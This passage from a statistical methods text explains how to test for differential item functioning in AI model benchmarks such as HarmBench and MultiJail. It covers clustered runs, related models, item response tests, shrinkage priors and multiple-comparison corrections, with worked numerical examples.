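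The mixed model measures the difference between two AI models with the same quirk. Mantel-Haenszel averages over quirks, which pulls the odds ratio towards 1, so the two methods' estimates are not comparable. If $\sigma$ is 2 logits, DIF of 1.5 logits in the mixed model corresponds to about 1 logit in the averaged pass rates.

The remaining option is a Mantel-Haenszel test adjusted for clusters, which are groups of correlated observations. Education researchers adapted Begg's 1999 method for data on students who share a classroom. Here, each AI model's runs form a cluster. The adjustment fits the logistic regression twice, first treating all runs as independent and then allowing for correlation within clusters. It then divides the Mantel-Haenszel chi-square by the ratio of the variances from the two fits. *DIFplus* (Dai, French and Finch, 2020) provides an R package that computes these tests.

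In the opening example, the correct ratio is 10, so the adjusted chi-square is 3.16 and the p-value is 0.08. This corrects most of the error, but the p-value is still below the exact value of 0.19 because adjusting for clusters does not remove the error of the large-sample approximation. An estimate of the ratio from 24 clusters would also be unreliable.

*Multilevel Generalized Mantel-Haenszel for Differential Item Functioning Detection* (2019) tested the adjustment on simulated items with four score levels. The ordinary test produced too many false alarms when every member of a cluster belonged to the same group, as with teaching method. Its false-alarm rate stayed at 5% when clusters contained members of both groups, as with students' gender. When each model's runs form a cluster, model family is like teaching method, because all runs of a model belong to one family, and language is like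 gender, because every model answers in both languages.

The reassuring result for the second kind may not hold for AI models, because DIF in the simulation was the same size in every cluster. A real model may have difficulty with one prompt in Chinese that other models don't share, and ten runs would repeat it ten times. It is therefore still safer to treat the whole model as the unit in paired comparisons too.

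The same simulations show that adding models increases power more than adding runs. With 2,500 simulated people in total, the adjusted tests had about 20 percentage points less power with 50 clusters of 50 than with 100 clusters of 25. The simulations used at least 50 clusters, more than twice the number of models in the worked example.

### Shared ancestry

All the methods so far treat the models as independent, but models from the same developer are not. Suppose a developer trained a base model on security exercises and then released four fine-tuned versions of it. All four may grant the network-intrusion request because of that training. Another thousand runs would measure their shared tendency more precisely, but the results would still reflect a single training decision.

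The design effect also applies when models share a base model. Suppose a family's 12 models are four versions each of three base models, and versions of the same base model have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 2.5, so the 12 models are worth about five independent ones. If both families have this structure, the smallest detectable difference at 50% pass rates rises from 2.3 to 3.6 logits. A test that treats all 24 models as independent would wrongly flag about 21% of DIF-free items at the 5% level, even with only one run per model.

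*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports direct evidence of this kind of dependence. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that accurate models would not count as similar just because both were right. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher between more accurate models. Stewart and colleagues warn that shared training within OpenAI and Anthropic may have inflated the DIF they found between the two developers on HarmBench.

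Sharing a developer is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. In the questionnaire study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same answer profile, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version differed clearly. Some models from different provider groups were more alike than models within a group.

Models from different developers also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculated that the answers of five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. Its method also counts agreement on correct answers as correlation, so 1.6 probably understates how much independent error-checking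 the models provide.

Similarity between models from different developers matters less for DIF than similarity between models from the same developer. If an item misleads every developer's models equally, it is a hard item, and comparing the groups cancels the effect. A tendency found only in one developer's models remains in the comparison and looks exactly like DIF.

A random effect for each base model helps if there are enough base models to estimate it. Linguists face the same problem with related languages. According to *Computational Typology* (2025), a random effect for each language family captures only part of the dependence because it ignores the structure inside the family. Linguists increasingly use a full family tree instead. A similar tree for AI models would have to record which model was built from which, and developers often do not publish that.

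With few models, the analyst can keep one model per base model, or repeat the analysis, leaving out each base model's versions in turn. Shuffling whole lineages (a base model and all its versions) is the strictest check, but it needs at least four lineages per family. With four in each family, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.03.

With a large public collection of models, researchers can also check whether an effect depends on one owner's fine-tuning. Zheng and Yang divided the owners who had uploaded the models into two halves, estimated the family differences separately in each, and compared which items had the most DIF and which family each item favoured. An effect that appears in both halves passes this check, but it may still come from a base model that both halves share.

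### From 16 models to 61 configurations on MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues' MultiJail study shows how far repeated sampling can enlarge a data set. They created 61 configurations from 16 base models by five developers, running most of the models at four sampling settings with temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. They ran each configuration ten times on 315 prompts in ten languages, which produced about 1.9 million responses.

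Zhang and colleagues chose ten passes after a simulation in which a single ability determined every model's chance of refusing. The main statistical component captured 24% of the variation in responses with one pass, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. These figures are roughly what averaging independent noise would produce (76% with ten passes and 90% with thirty). In the simulation, everything apart from ability and prompt difficulty was run-to-run noise, so more passes could remove it. Real models also have lasting quirks that more passes can't remove, so the gain from ten passes will be smaller if those quirks are large.

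Configurations of the same base model agreed on individual responses at 0.48 to 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their estimated abilities, however, were almost identical, with an intraclass correlation of 0.997. The average gap in ability was 0.044 between configurations of the same model and 0.465 between different models with similar failure rates.

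Zhang and colleagues conclude that the configurations share a core safety profile but add information that makes the estimates more reliable. This is reasonable for ability, because each configuration's estimate draws on 31,500 responses, so random differences between runs largely cancel out. There is much less independent evidence for estimating DIF on one prompt in one language, because all the responses, however many there are, come from 16 base models, several of them closely related.

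The study's main finding about English was that it was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These 22 came from only about six base models and three developers. They included all 16 Grok configurations of four base models, the four DeepSeek configurations of a single base model, and two Claude configurations.

To check whether the extra configurations had produced the results, Zhang and colleagues refitted their statistical model with one configuration per base model. English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 base models (37.5%), compared with 36.1% in the full analysis. No model moved by more than one place in the ability ranking, and theft remained the harm category with the largest language-specific difficulties.

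The refit supports the study's claims about ability and broad patterns. The comparison does not show whether the same individual prompts had DIF with 16 models as with 61. To act on particular prompts, an analyst would need that result and the wider uncertainty intervals that 16 models would give.

The study also estimated prompt-specific DIF from separate sets of passes, and these estimates had an average correlation of 0.89. Running the same models again would therefore give similar values, but this does not show that a new developer's models would behave the same way.

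A test that held out each developer in turn comes closer to answering that question. It used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe response receives a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The statistical model's AUC was 0.94 when the held-out responses were a random sample and 0.83 when they all came from one developer. In the second case, a table of average refusal rates for each prompt and language did better, at 0.86. Much of the information about prompts carries over to new developers, but the random split makes prediction look easier than it is for untested models.

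### Chatbot runs as artificial students

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, counted each run as an examinee. They gave two tests to six chatbots (an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude). The tests were a 22-question chemistry test that 931 students had taken and a 40-question section of a university entrance exam with over 4,800 test takers. The researchers attached the whole test to a prompt in each chatbot's web interface and asked for a list of answers, repeating this 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions. They treated each of the 120 answer lists as an "artificial student".

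If runs of the same chatbot had a correlation of 0.8 on an item, the 120 runs would provide about as much information as seven independent examinees. The actual correlation could be lower, but there would still be only six chatbots, two from each of three developers. The results can support claims about how these six chatbots compare with students, but the p-values do not support claims about chatbots in general.

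Zeinfeld and colleagues tested for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of 60 students and repeating the analysis 50 times for each test. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any repetition, and on the chemistry test it mostly flagged a few questions that were poor measures of ability. This check cannot detect the clustering problem, because 60 different students are independent, unlike 20 runs of one chatbot. A closer imitation would draw six students at random and enter each one 20 times, with a few answers changed in each copy.

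Another problem with the study is that Mantel-Haenszel flagged all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, 10 on each test, but always as favoring the opposite group. A reversed group label in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis is a more likely explanation than a disagreement between the methods, although Zeinfeld and colleagues treat it as a disagreement and prefer logistic regression. On chemistry question 6, for example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs answered correctly, and the two groups' overall scores were similar, yet Mantel-Haenszel showed an advantage for the chatbots.

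## Testing with item response models

The Mantel-Haenszel and logistic-regression tests take each model's score as given and compare models with similar scores. An item response analysis estimates the abilities and the item parameters together, then tests whether an item's parameters differ between groups. It measures DIF directly as a shift in difficulty or discrimination, and it can place models that answered different items on one scale. But it requires more assumptions, and a few dozen AI models provide little data for checking them.

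### The likelihood-ratio test

The most common IRT test compares two fits of the same data. Diaz, Brooks and Johanson (2021), in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, call them the compact and augmented models. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the anchor items and give each one the same parameters in both groups. Let the groups' mean abilities differ.
2. Fit the compact version, in which the studied item also has the same parameters in both groups.
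3. Fit the augmented version, in which the studied item has its own parameters in each group.
4. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods: $G^2=2(\ln L_{\text{augmented}}-\ln L_{\text{compact}})$.
5. Compare $G^2$ with a chi-square distribution, as in the logistic-regression test. There is one degree of freedom if only the difficulty is free, and there are two if the discrimination is free too.

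The 24 models from the Mantel-Haenszel example can illustrate the arithmetic. Each family has four models in each ability band. In the lower, middle and upper bands, two, three and four of family A's models passed the item, compared with one, one and three of family B's. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that a long set of anchor items has fixed the abilities in the three bands at −1.5, 0 and 1.5 logits, and that the one-parameter formula holds.

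| Fit | Difficulty for A | Difficulty for B | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | −0.46 | −0.46 | −14.31 |
| Augmented | −1.45 | 0.46 | −12.43 |

The estimated DIF is 1.91 logits. The log-likelihoods differ by 1.88, so $G^2$ is 3.77 and the p-value is 0.052. If both fits also estimate discrimination, and the augmented fit estimates it separately for each family, $G^2$ is 3.62 on two degrees of freedom and the p-value rises to 0.16. Allowing for non-uniform DIF makes the test less sensitive to uniform DIF.

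### The Wald and score tests

Two other tests use the same models, but each requires fitting only one of them. The Wald test fits the augmented model and divides the estimated DIF by its standard error. The score test fits the compact model and measures how steeply the log-likelihood would rise if the studied item's parameters were allowed to differ.

In the example, the squared Wald statistic is 3.59 (p = 0.058) and the score statistic is 3.71 (p = 0.054). Both are close to the likelihood-ratio result because all three tests rely on the same large-sample approximation, so their agreement is not evidence that the approximation is sound. Shuffling the family labels within bands still gives p = 0.19.

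With larger groups, the choice between the three tests hardly matters. In *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, Paek (2009) simulated groups of 100 to 500 people. The tests' detection rates differed by at most about 3 percentage points for uniform DIF and 4.5 for non-uniform DIF, with the Wald test generally the weakest. Freeing fewer parameters made more difference than the choice of test. With 100 people per group and a difficulty shift of 0.45, the likelihood-ratio test detected uniform DIF 39% of the time when it tested for uniform DIF alone, and 32% when it tested for uniform and non-uniform DIF together.

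If every item is provisionally treated as an anchor, the score test can check all 398 of HarmBench's usable items with one compact fit, whereas likelihood-ratio tests would need 399 fits. The score test also avoids the augmented fit, which is the most likely to fail when a group has few AI models.

### Too many parameters for too few models

Stewart and colleagues had 81 models and 398 items. A two-parameter analysis of that size estimates 81 abilities, 398 difficulties and 398 discriminations, or 877 quantities. The one-parameter version estimates 479. Giving every item separate parameters for closed and open-weight models would add 796 to the two-parameter version, for a total of 1,673.

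Each item has only 81 of the 32,238 responses. In the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, an item's difficulty and discrimination for Anthropic's models would be estimated from 11 responses. Many programs reduce the number of parameters by treating abilities as draws from a normal distribution, so that they estimate only a mean and a variance of ability for each group. Eleven models are too few to check whether the distribution is normal.

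Of the item parameters, discrimination is the hardest to estimate with few models. It describes how the pass rate changes with ability, so estimating it requires passes and failures across a range of abilities. If 11 models have abilities with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and the item has medium difficulty and a true discrimination of 1, the standard error of the estimated discrimination is about 0.8. A 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to 2.6, which covers both items that barely distinguish models and items that distinguish them very sharply.

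Perfect separation can also make the estimate infinite. For an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, this would happen about 23% of the time in a family with 12 models in the example's three ability bands. With two such families, it would happen in at least one about 41% of the time. It would be rarer if abilities were spread out instead of clumped at three values.

Software often avoids infinite estimates by adding a prior, which is an assumption about plausible values. The estimates can then depend heavily on the choice of prior and fitting method. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fitted the same responses from about 100 AI models by two methods. The two methods' difficulty estimates from the one-parameter model had an average correlation of 0.93, but their discrimination estimates from the two-parameter model had a correlation of only 0.13. One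 method had pulled the discriminations towards zero.

The study split its 102 models into random halves and used the better method to estimate the items' discriminations in each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61 on average, which the study reports as strong agreement. That may be enough to describe a whole benchmark, but it implies that much of the variation in the estimates among items was noise, even with 51 models. If the standard formula relating reliability to test length also applies to the number of models, the correlation between two groups of 11 would be about 0.26.

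### When the chi-square cutoff fails

The chi-square distribution describes $G^2$ accurately when the log-likelihood is shaped like a parabola near its peak, as it roughly is for a group with many passes and many failures. If all 11 models in a group pass, the log-likelihood has no peak.

The size of the error depends on the item. In the three-band example, if neither family had an advantage and the abilities were known, the one-degree test would flag the item 4.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. If each of 24 equally able models had an 88% chance of passing an easy item, the same test would flag that item 7.3% of the time.

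These cases are favourable because only the difficulty has to be estimated. When discriminations are estimated too, the estimates are often infinite, so there is little reason to trust the chi-square cutoff with two degrees of freedom. With a few dozen models, an analyst can estimate fewer parameters, constrain them with priors or penalties, or replace the chi-square distribution with a simulated one.

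### A one-parameter model

The simplest adaptation is to give every item the same discrimination. The studied item then has one difficulty per group, and the test has one degree of freedom. This assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. It also rules out non-uniform DIF, which a test could hardly detect with groups this small anyway.

If the assumption is wrong and the groups differ in ability, the test produces false DIF. An item with a discrimination of $a_j$ magnifies an ability gap of $G$ by $a_j$, but the one-parameter fit expects the average magnification $\bar a$. The difference appears as DIF of about

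$$(a_j-\bar a)\,G.$$

This bias is larger than the bias in Mantel-Haenszel with thin matching, which is also multiplied by $(1-r)$ because matching on the total score removes most of the ability gap.

Diaz and colleagues measured the consequences in simulations of 50 items without DIF. The discriminations averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table shows how often the one-parameter likelihood-ratio test flagged an item.

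| Ability gap (standard deviations) | 500 people per group | 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 13.1% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 34.7% |

The rate for Mantel-Haenszel without the continuity correction stayed close to 5% throughout. With large groups that differed in ability, the rate for the item response test reached 9.5% even when the fitted one-parameter formula was correct, so the wrong formula may not explain all of the excess. Diaz and colleagues had also loosened the program's convergence setting, which may have contributed, although they expected it to have little effect.

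A bias of about 0.2 logits would produce rates like those in the bottom row. With 12 AI models per group, the standard error is at least 0.82 logits, so the same bias would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 6%. But real evaluations may have a wider range of discriminations. On MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues estimated values from 0.27 to 8.11, with a mean of 2.72. If two groups differed in ability by 0.5 on that scale, an item with a discrimination of 5 would show false DIF of over 1 logit. A one-parameter test is therefore reasonable for small groups of similar ability but risky when one group is much stronger.

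### Priors and penalties that shrink DIF

The analyst can also keep a DIF term for every item but pull it towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value. The ridge penalty does this, and it amounts to a normal prior on each item's DIF with mean 0 and standard deviation $\omega$. If the unshrunk estimate is $\hat\delta$ with standard error $\text{SE}$, the shrunken estimate is approximately

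$$\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+\text{SE}^2}\,\hat\delta.$$

Shrinkage reduces an estimate more when its standard error is larger. In the 24-model example, $\hat\delta$ is 1.91 with a standard error of 1.01, and shrinkage with an $\omega$ of 0.5 reduces it to 0.38. If the standard error were 0.1, as in a study of about a thousand people per group, the same $\omega$ would reduce the estimate by only 4%.

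A lasso penalty subtracts $\lambda|\delta|$ from the log-likelihood for each item. Unlike the normal prior, it can set an estimate to exactly zero. In the example, a $\lambda$ of 1 gives a DIF of 0.94 logits, and a $\lambda$ of 2 gives zero. An analyst who chose 2 might list the item as free of DIF, but a zero from a small study mostly reflects the penalty, and the same responses are compatible with very large DIF.

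Shrinkage can also replace anchor items, because it favours one position of the scale over the others. The normal prior and the lasso lead to different positions. In Wallin and Huang's five-item example, the true DIF values are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. The lasso criterion minimises the sum of the absolute values, which puts the median item at zero and recovers the true values. A normal prior makes the sum of squares small, which puts the mean at zero. The three items without DIF then appear to have DIF of −0.28, and the other two 0.32 and 0.52, before any further shrinkage.

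The lasso is correct here because most items have no DIF. If the third item also had DIF of 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the two items without DIF would appear to favour the other group. A normal prior is suitable when there are many small differences that balance out across items. Neither method is suitable when most items disadvantage the same group.

Ordinary p-values are no longer valid after a penalty has selected which items have DIF. Wallin and Huang point out that refitting the selected items without the penalty reduces the shrinkage but does not account for the selection.

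### Simulated reference distributions

The bootstrap from the logistic-regression test can also replace the chi-square cutoff here. The analyst uses the compact version to generate artificial responses to every item, then runs the whole test on each artificial data set. If the analyst picked anchors from the real data or chose a penalty strength, they must repeat those steps for each artificial data set.

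For the three-band example, calculating the p-value from the probabilities of all possible results gives 0.07. The chi-square test gave 0.052, and shuffling labels within bands gave 0.19. The 0.07 is lower than the shuffled value because the simulation assumes that the abilities and the one-parameter curve are correct. Shuffling makes neither assumption, and it tends to give p-values that are too high.

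A simulation also reproduces only the kinds of variation that the compact version includes. Both IRT formulas imply that a model with higher ability has a higher chance of passing every item, but real models often break that rule. Luo and colleagues compared two variants of Mistral 7B whose totals differed by 17 out of 5,761 items. On one 250-item task, one variant did about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Simulated models would not have such quirks. If several related real models share a quirk, the real $G^2$ values will be more spread out than the simulated ones, and the test will flag too many items.

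### The MultiJail model

Zhang and colleagues used shrinkage on a large scale. For configuration $j$ responding to prompt $i$ in language $L$, their formula is

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first bracket is ability and the second is difficulty.

| Term | Meaning | Number to estimate |
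|---|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | The configuration's overall tendency to refuse | 61 |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much stronger or weaker it is in language $L$ than in English | 549 |
| $\beta_i$ | The prompt's difficulty in English | 315 |
| $\gamma_L$ | The added difficulty of language $L$ for all prompts | 9 |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | The prompt's added difficulty in language $L$, which is the DIF | 2,835 |
| $\alpha_i$ | The prompt's discrimination | 315 |

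English is the reference language, so $\delta_{jL}$, $\gamma_L$ and $\tau_{iL}$ are zero for English. That leaves 4,084 quantities to estimate from the responses of 16 base models. More than two-thirds of those quantities are DIF terms.

The formula alone does not determine all these terms, because making a language harder by 0.5 and lowering every prompt's DIF in that language by 0.5 changes no prediction. Priors resolve this ambiguity. Forty anchor prompts, chosen for their small differences between languages, have a normal prior of $\mathcal N(0, 0.01)$ on $\tau_{iL}$, which keeps their DIF near zero without fixing it at zero.

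The general prior on the DIF terms is a horseshoe. In its standard form, each $\tau_{iL}$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that is the product of two scales. One scale is shared by all the terms and is usually small, so it pulls most of them close to zero. The other is specific to each term and can occasionally be very large, so the term for a prompt with strong evidence of DIF is shrunk only a little. A normal prior would shrink that term in the same proportion as any other term measured equally precisely.

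The horseshoe prior assumes that most prompts have little DIF and a few have a lot, but the estimates don't clearly fit this pattern. The median size of $\tau_{iL}$ was 0.46. Because $\alpha_i$ multiplies $\tau_{iL}$, a value of 0.46 equals about 1.25 logits for a prompt of average discrimination, 0.12 for the least discriminating prompt, and 3.7 for the most discriminating. Ranking prompts by $\tau_{iL}$ therefore doesn't rank them by the effect on the odds of a safe response.

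Zhang and colleagues argue that the horseshoe prior separates general language difficulty from DIF. The correlation between $\gamma_L$ and the average $\tau_{iL}$ had an absolute value of 0.08 with the horseshoe and 0.19 with a normal prior, but with only nine languages, this difference could easily be due to chance. Held-out predictions are better evidence that the DIF terms capture something real about these models, since removing $\tau_{iL}$ lowered the AUC on a random fifth of the data from 0.94 to 0.89.

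The two-parameter model fitted much better than the one-parameter model, with a log-likelihood of −285,081 compared with −300,178. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference, is 30,194 for 315 extra parameters. This comparison treats all 1.9 million responses as independent, but most base models answered each prompt 40 times in each language. Even after dividing by 40, the statistic is 755, well above the 5% cutoff of about 357. MultiJail items therefore do seem to differ in discrimination.

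The formula still gives each prompt the same discrimination in every language, so it cannot represent the non-uniform DIF that the logistic-regression check flagged. The choice of English as the reference language also affects which prompts show the most DIF. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference, and the lists of the 100 prompts with the highest DIF for any two reference languages typically had about 55 prompts in common. That is far more than chance would produce, but not enough to treat any one list as final.

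### Translated benchmarks and the 48% flag rate

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar and colleagues) used a simpler method on two translated benchmarks. The study tested 102 models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 models on a multilingual version of MMLU in seven. It fitted a one-parameter item response model to each language separately, and for MMLU to each subject area as well, then compared the item difficulties with those in English.

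Separate fits have separate scales, so the study used anchor items to align them. A correction of this kind takes the form

$$\Delta b_j=(b_{j,L}-b_{j,\text{English}})-\text{the average of the same difference over the anchors}.$$

The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. The study divided each shift in difficulty by a standard error based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely the responses determine an item's difficulty, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 5%.

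On MGSM, the flag rate averaged 48.3% and ranged from 34% to 63% across languages, with Swahili and Telugu the highest. On MMLU, it averaged 31.8%, but Swahili reached 69% and the other five languages ranged from 21% to 27%. Without Swahili, the MMLU average would be 24%. The MGSM average excludes the 63 anchors. If none of them has DIF, about 36% of the full benchmark has significant DIF in an average language.

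The standard errors do not account for the fact that the same models answered in both languages, or that the study picked its anchors from the responses it then tested. A Fisher-information standard error depends only on the number of models and their chances of passing.

Neither ignoring the pairing nor picking anchors can explain a rate of 48%. Ignoring the pairing usually leads to fewer flags. Picking anchors has a limited effect because, if no item had DIF, setting aside the quarter of items with the smallest apparent shifts would leave all the chance flags among the other three-quarters. At a 5% significance level, this would raise the false-alarm rate to at most 6.7%. The anchors could do more harm if they shared a shift, because the correction would then pass it on to every other item.

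Unequal discrimination is a more serious concern. The study's two-parameter models fit better than its one-parameter models in every language and subject area, and on MGSM the estimated discriminations had a standard deviation of 0.58. Part of that spread is noise, so this calculation assumes a true standard deviation of 0.5. If the AI models were 1 logit weaker in another language than in English, a typical item without DIF would appear to shift by about 0.5 logits. With 102 AI models and pass rates near 75%, the standard error of the shift is about 0.32. Roughly 29% of items without DIF would then be significant at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of tests.

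This calculation is rough, and it can't account for the largest shifts. The correction for multiple tests would also remove some of those flags. But false DIF of this kind grows with the gap in ability, so it would be most common in the languages that models handle worst. One would also expect translation to cause the most real DIF in those languages, so the high rates for Swahili and Telugu could come from either source.

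Resampling whole models would account for both the pairing and the choice of anchors. The analyst draws 102 models at random with replacement, keeps each model's answers in all languages together, refits every language, picks the anchors again and recalculates the shifts. The standard deviation of an item's shift over a thousand such draws estimates the standard error of that shift. The study fitted 159 IRT models in under one hour of processor time, so a thousand draws for the 11 MGSM languages would take roughly 70 hours. Many of the models may be fine-tuned from the same base models, in which case the analyst should resample whole lineages.

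Resampling would not remove the false DIF caused by unequal discrimination, because every draw has the same bias. To check for this bias, the analyst can simulate responses from a two-parameter model with no DIF and a realistic ability gap between languages, then run the one-parameter analysis on them. The share of items flagged shows how much of the 48% could arise without any DIF.

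## Limiting false alarms across hundreds of items

HarmBench has 398 usable items. If none of them had DIF and an analyst tested each one independently at the 5% level, about 20 would still come out significant, and at least one false flag would be nearly certain. Short tests have the same problem. *Item-Focussed Trees for the Detection of Differential Item Functioning* (2016) puts the chance of at least one false flag at 34% for 8 items and 64% for 20.

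An analyst can limit either the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false flag in a set of tests, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. Limiting the family-wise rate lets the analyst trust each flag on its own, whereas an analyst who limits the false discovery rate accepts a few false flags in a long list.

### Which tests to count

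Every correction depends on the number of tests, so the analyst has to fix that number before seeing any results. Suppose an analyst groups the models by developer, by access type and by generation, and matches on two different scores for each grouping. That makes six tests per item, or 2,388 in all, and without any DIF about 119 would be significant at the 5% level. If the six tests were independent and the analyst reported every item that any of them flagged, each item's false-alarm rate would be 26%. The analyst should either correct for all 2,388 tests or name one grouping and one matching score as the main analysis, and use the other five analyses only to question its flags.

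Stewart and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each combination of matching score and group comparison. With 11 matching scores and two comparisons, their Mantel-Haenszel screen had 22 sets of tests, each with its own 5% family-wise error rate. Even without DIF, we would expect about one of the 22 sets to contain a false flag. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% for the whole screen would require a rate of about 0.23% for each set.

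The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of groups. Five developers form ten pairs, which means 3,980 tests on HarmBench. *Evaluating Four Methods for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in Large-Scale Assessments* (2024) warns that testing in pairs inflates false alarms and can hide patterns across groups, and that the usual Bonferroni adjustment can be too conservative. Zheng and Yang instead summarise each item by the gap between the family it favours most and the family it favours least. One test of that gap can replace the ten pairwise tests, and the analyst can then compare individual pairs only for the items it flags.

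Groupings may also share models. An and Kim (2025) point out in *Beg to DIFfer* that overlapping categories affect the statistical validity of DIF analyses. On HarmBench, about 30 of the 48 closed models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a quirk of one developer's models can cause an item to be flagged in both the developer comparison and the access-type comparison. The two flags are therefore not independent evidence of DIF.

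### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose an analyst tests ten items, and the six smallest p-values are those in the table. The other four are all above 0.20.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
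| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, all six items are significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests and applies the same limit of 0.005 to every item. It flags only the first item.

Holm's procedure also controls the family-wise error rate, but its limit loosens with each successive p-value. It divides 5% by 10 for the smallest p-value, by 9 for the next and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Here it flags the first two items and stops at the third.

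The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. Each p-value's limit is its rank, counting from the smallest, divided by the number of tests and multiplied by the chosen rate, here 5%. The analyst finds the last row in which the p-value is within its limit and flags that item and every item above it. Here that is the fourth row, so the procedure flags four items. They include the third item, which an analyst checking each row separately would miss because its p-value is over its limit. Thronson (2023), in *Examining Existing Methods of Bias Detection in Standardized Testing*, set the rate at 10% for DIF tests, which would flag all six items here.

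The Benjamini-Hochberg p-value cutoff becomes more lenient as more items are flagged. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used the procedure at 5% on the 187 non-anchor MGSM items in each language. If half of those items were flagged, the cutoff would be about 0.025, compared with 0.00027 under Bonferroni.

### What the corrections did in simulations

*Controlling Type 1 Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* (Kim, 2010) applied all three corrections to four DIF tests. The simulated exams had 20 or 40 items, 10% of them with DIF, and 1,000 or 2,000 test takers. The table gives the Mantel-Haenszel results for 40 items and two groups of 1,000 with equal ability.

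| Correction | Items without DIF flagged | Items with a difficulty shift of 0.5 flagged | Items with a shift of 1 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 48% | 100% |
| Bonferroni | 4% | 12% | 100% |
| Holm | 4% | 12% | 100% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 8% | 23% | 100% |

Holm did barely better than Bonferroni because Holm's significance thresholds hardly change until it has flagged a large share of the items. Kim concludes that all three corrections were effective and that Benjamini-Hochberg offered the best balance.

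That conclusion is too favourable. Flagging 4% of the 36 sound items produces an average of 1.4 false flags per exam, while a working Bonferroni correction would allow an average of no more than 0.05. The correction makes the cutoff stricter, but it works only if the p-values are right, and the uncorrected test had a false-alarm rate of 17% instead of 5%. The items with DIF were all harder for the same group, which probably distorted the total score used for matching.

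The failure was worse when one group's abilities were less spread out than the other's. Logistic regression then flagged between 25% and 70% of the sound items, even after a Bonferroni correction. On the 40-item exam with 1,000 people per group, the uncorrected regression detected the smaller shift more often than the larger one, which suggests that bias produced many of its flags. *Applying a multiple comparison control to IRT item-fit testing* (2020) similarly found that, in a test of whether items fit an IRT model, corrections controlled error rates when every item fit but not when some didn't.

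With a few dozen models, biases of this size are small compared with the noise in a single item, so they distort the error rate less. The loss of power is a much bigger problem.

### The smallest p-value that few models can produce

With six models in each group and no ability bands, there are 924 ways to divide the 12 models into two groups. The most uneven result is that all six of one developer's models pass an item and all six of the other's fail. Only that division and its mirror image are this uneven, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/924, or about 0.0022. A Bonferroni correction over 400 items requires a p-value of 0.000125 or less, which no item can reach, however large its DIF.

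| Models per group | Smallest two-sided p-value | Items that must reach it before Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% flags any of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0079 | 64 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 18 |
| 7 | 0.00058 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.00016 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.00004 | 1 |

Two groups of equal size need at least nine models each to pass the Bonferroni limit. Ability bands make the limit harder to pass because they rule out every division that moves a label from one band to another.

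Even with larger groups, easy and hard items may be unable to reach the Bonferroni limit. With 12 models per group, an item can reach it only if between 10 and 14 of the 24 models pass. OpenAI's models passed 87% of the HarmBench items on average and Anthropic's passed 89%, so a typical item had about four failures among 32 models. Even if all four failures came from Anthropic's models, the exact p-value would be 0.009, which is above the limit for hundreds of items.

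Tarone's 1990 version of the Bonferroni correction counts only the items that can reach the significance limit, because the others can't produce false flags. Suppose 120 of 400 items have at least nine passes and nine failures across two groups of 12 models. Each of these items can reach a p-value of 0.00034, and no other item can get below 0.0013. Dividing 5% by 120 gives a limit of 0.00042, more than three times the ordinary Bonferroni limit. The count has to be based on the pooled passes and failures, as with the rule for dropping uninformative items.

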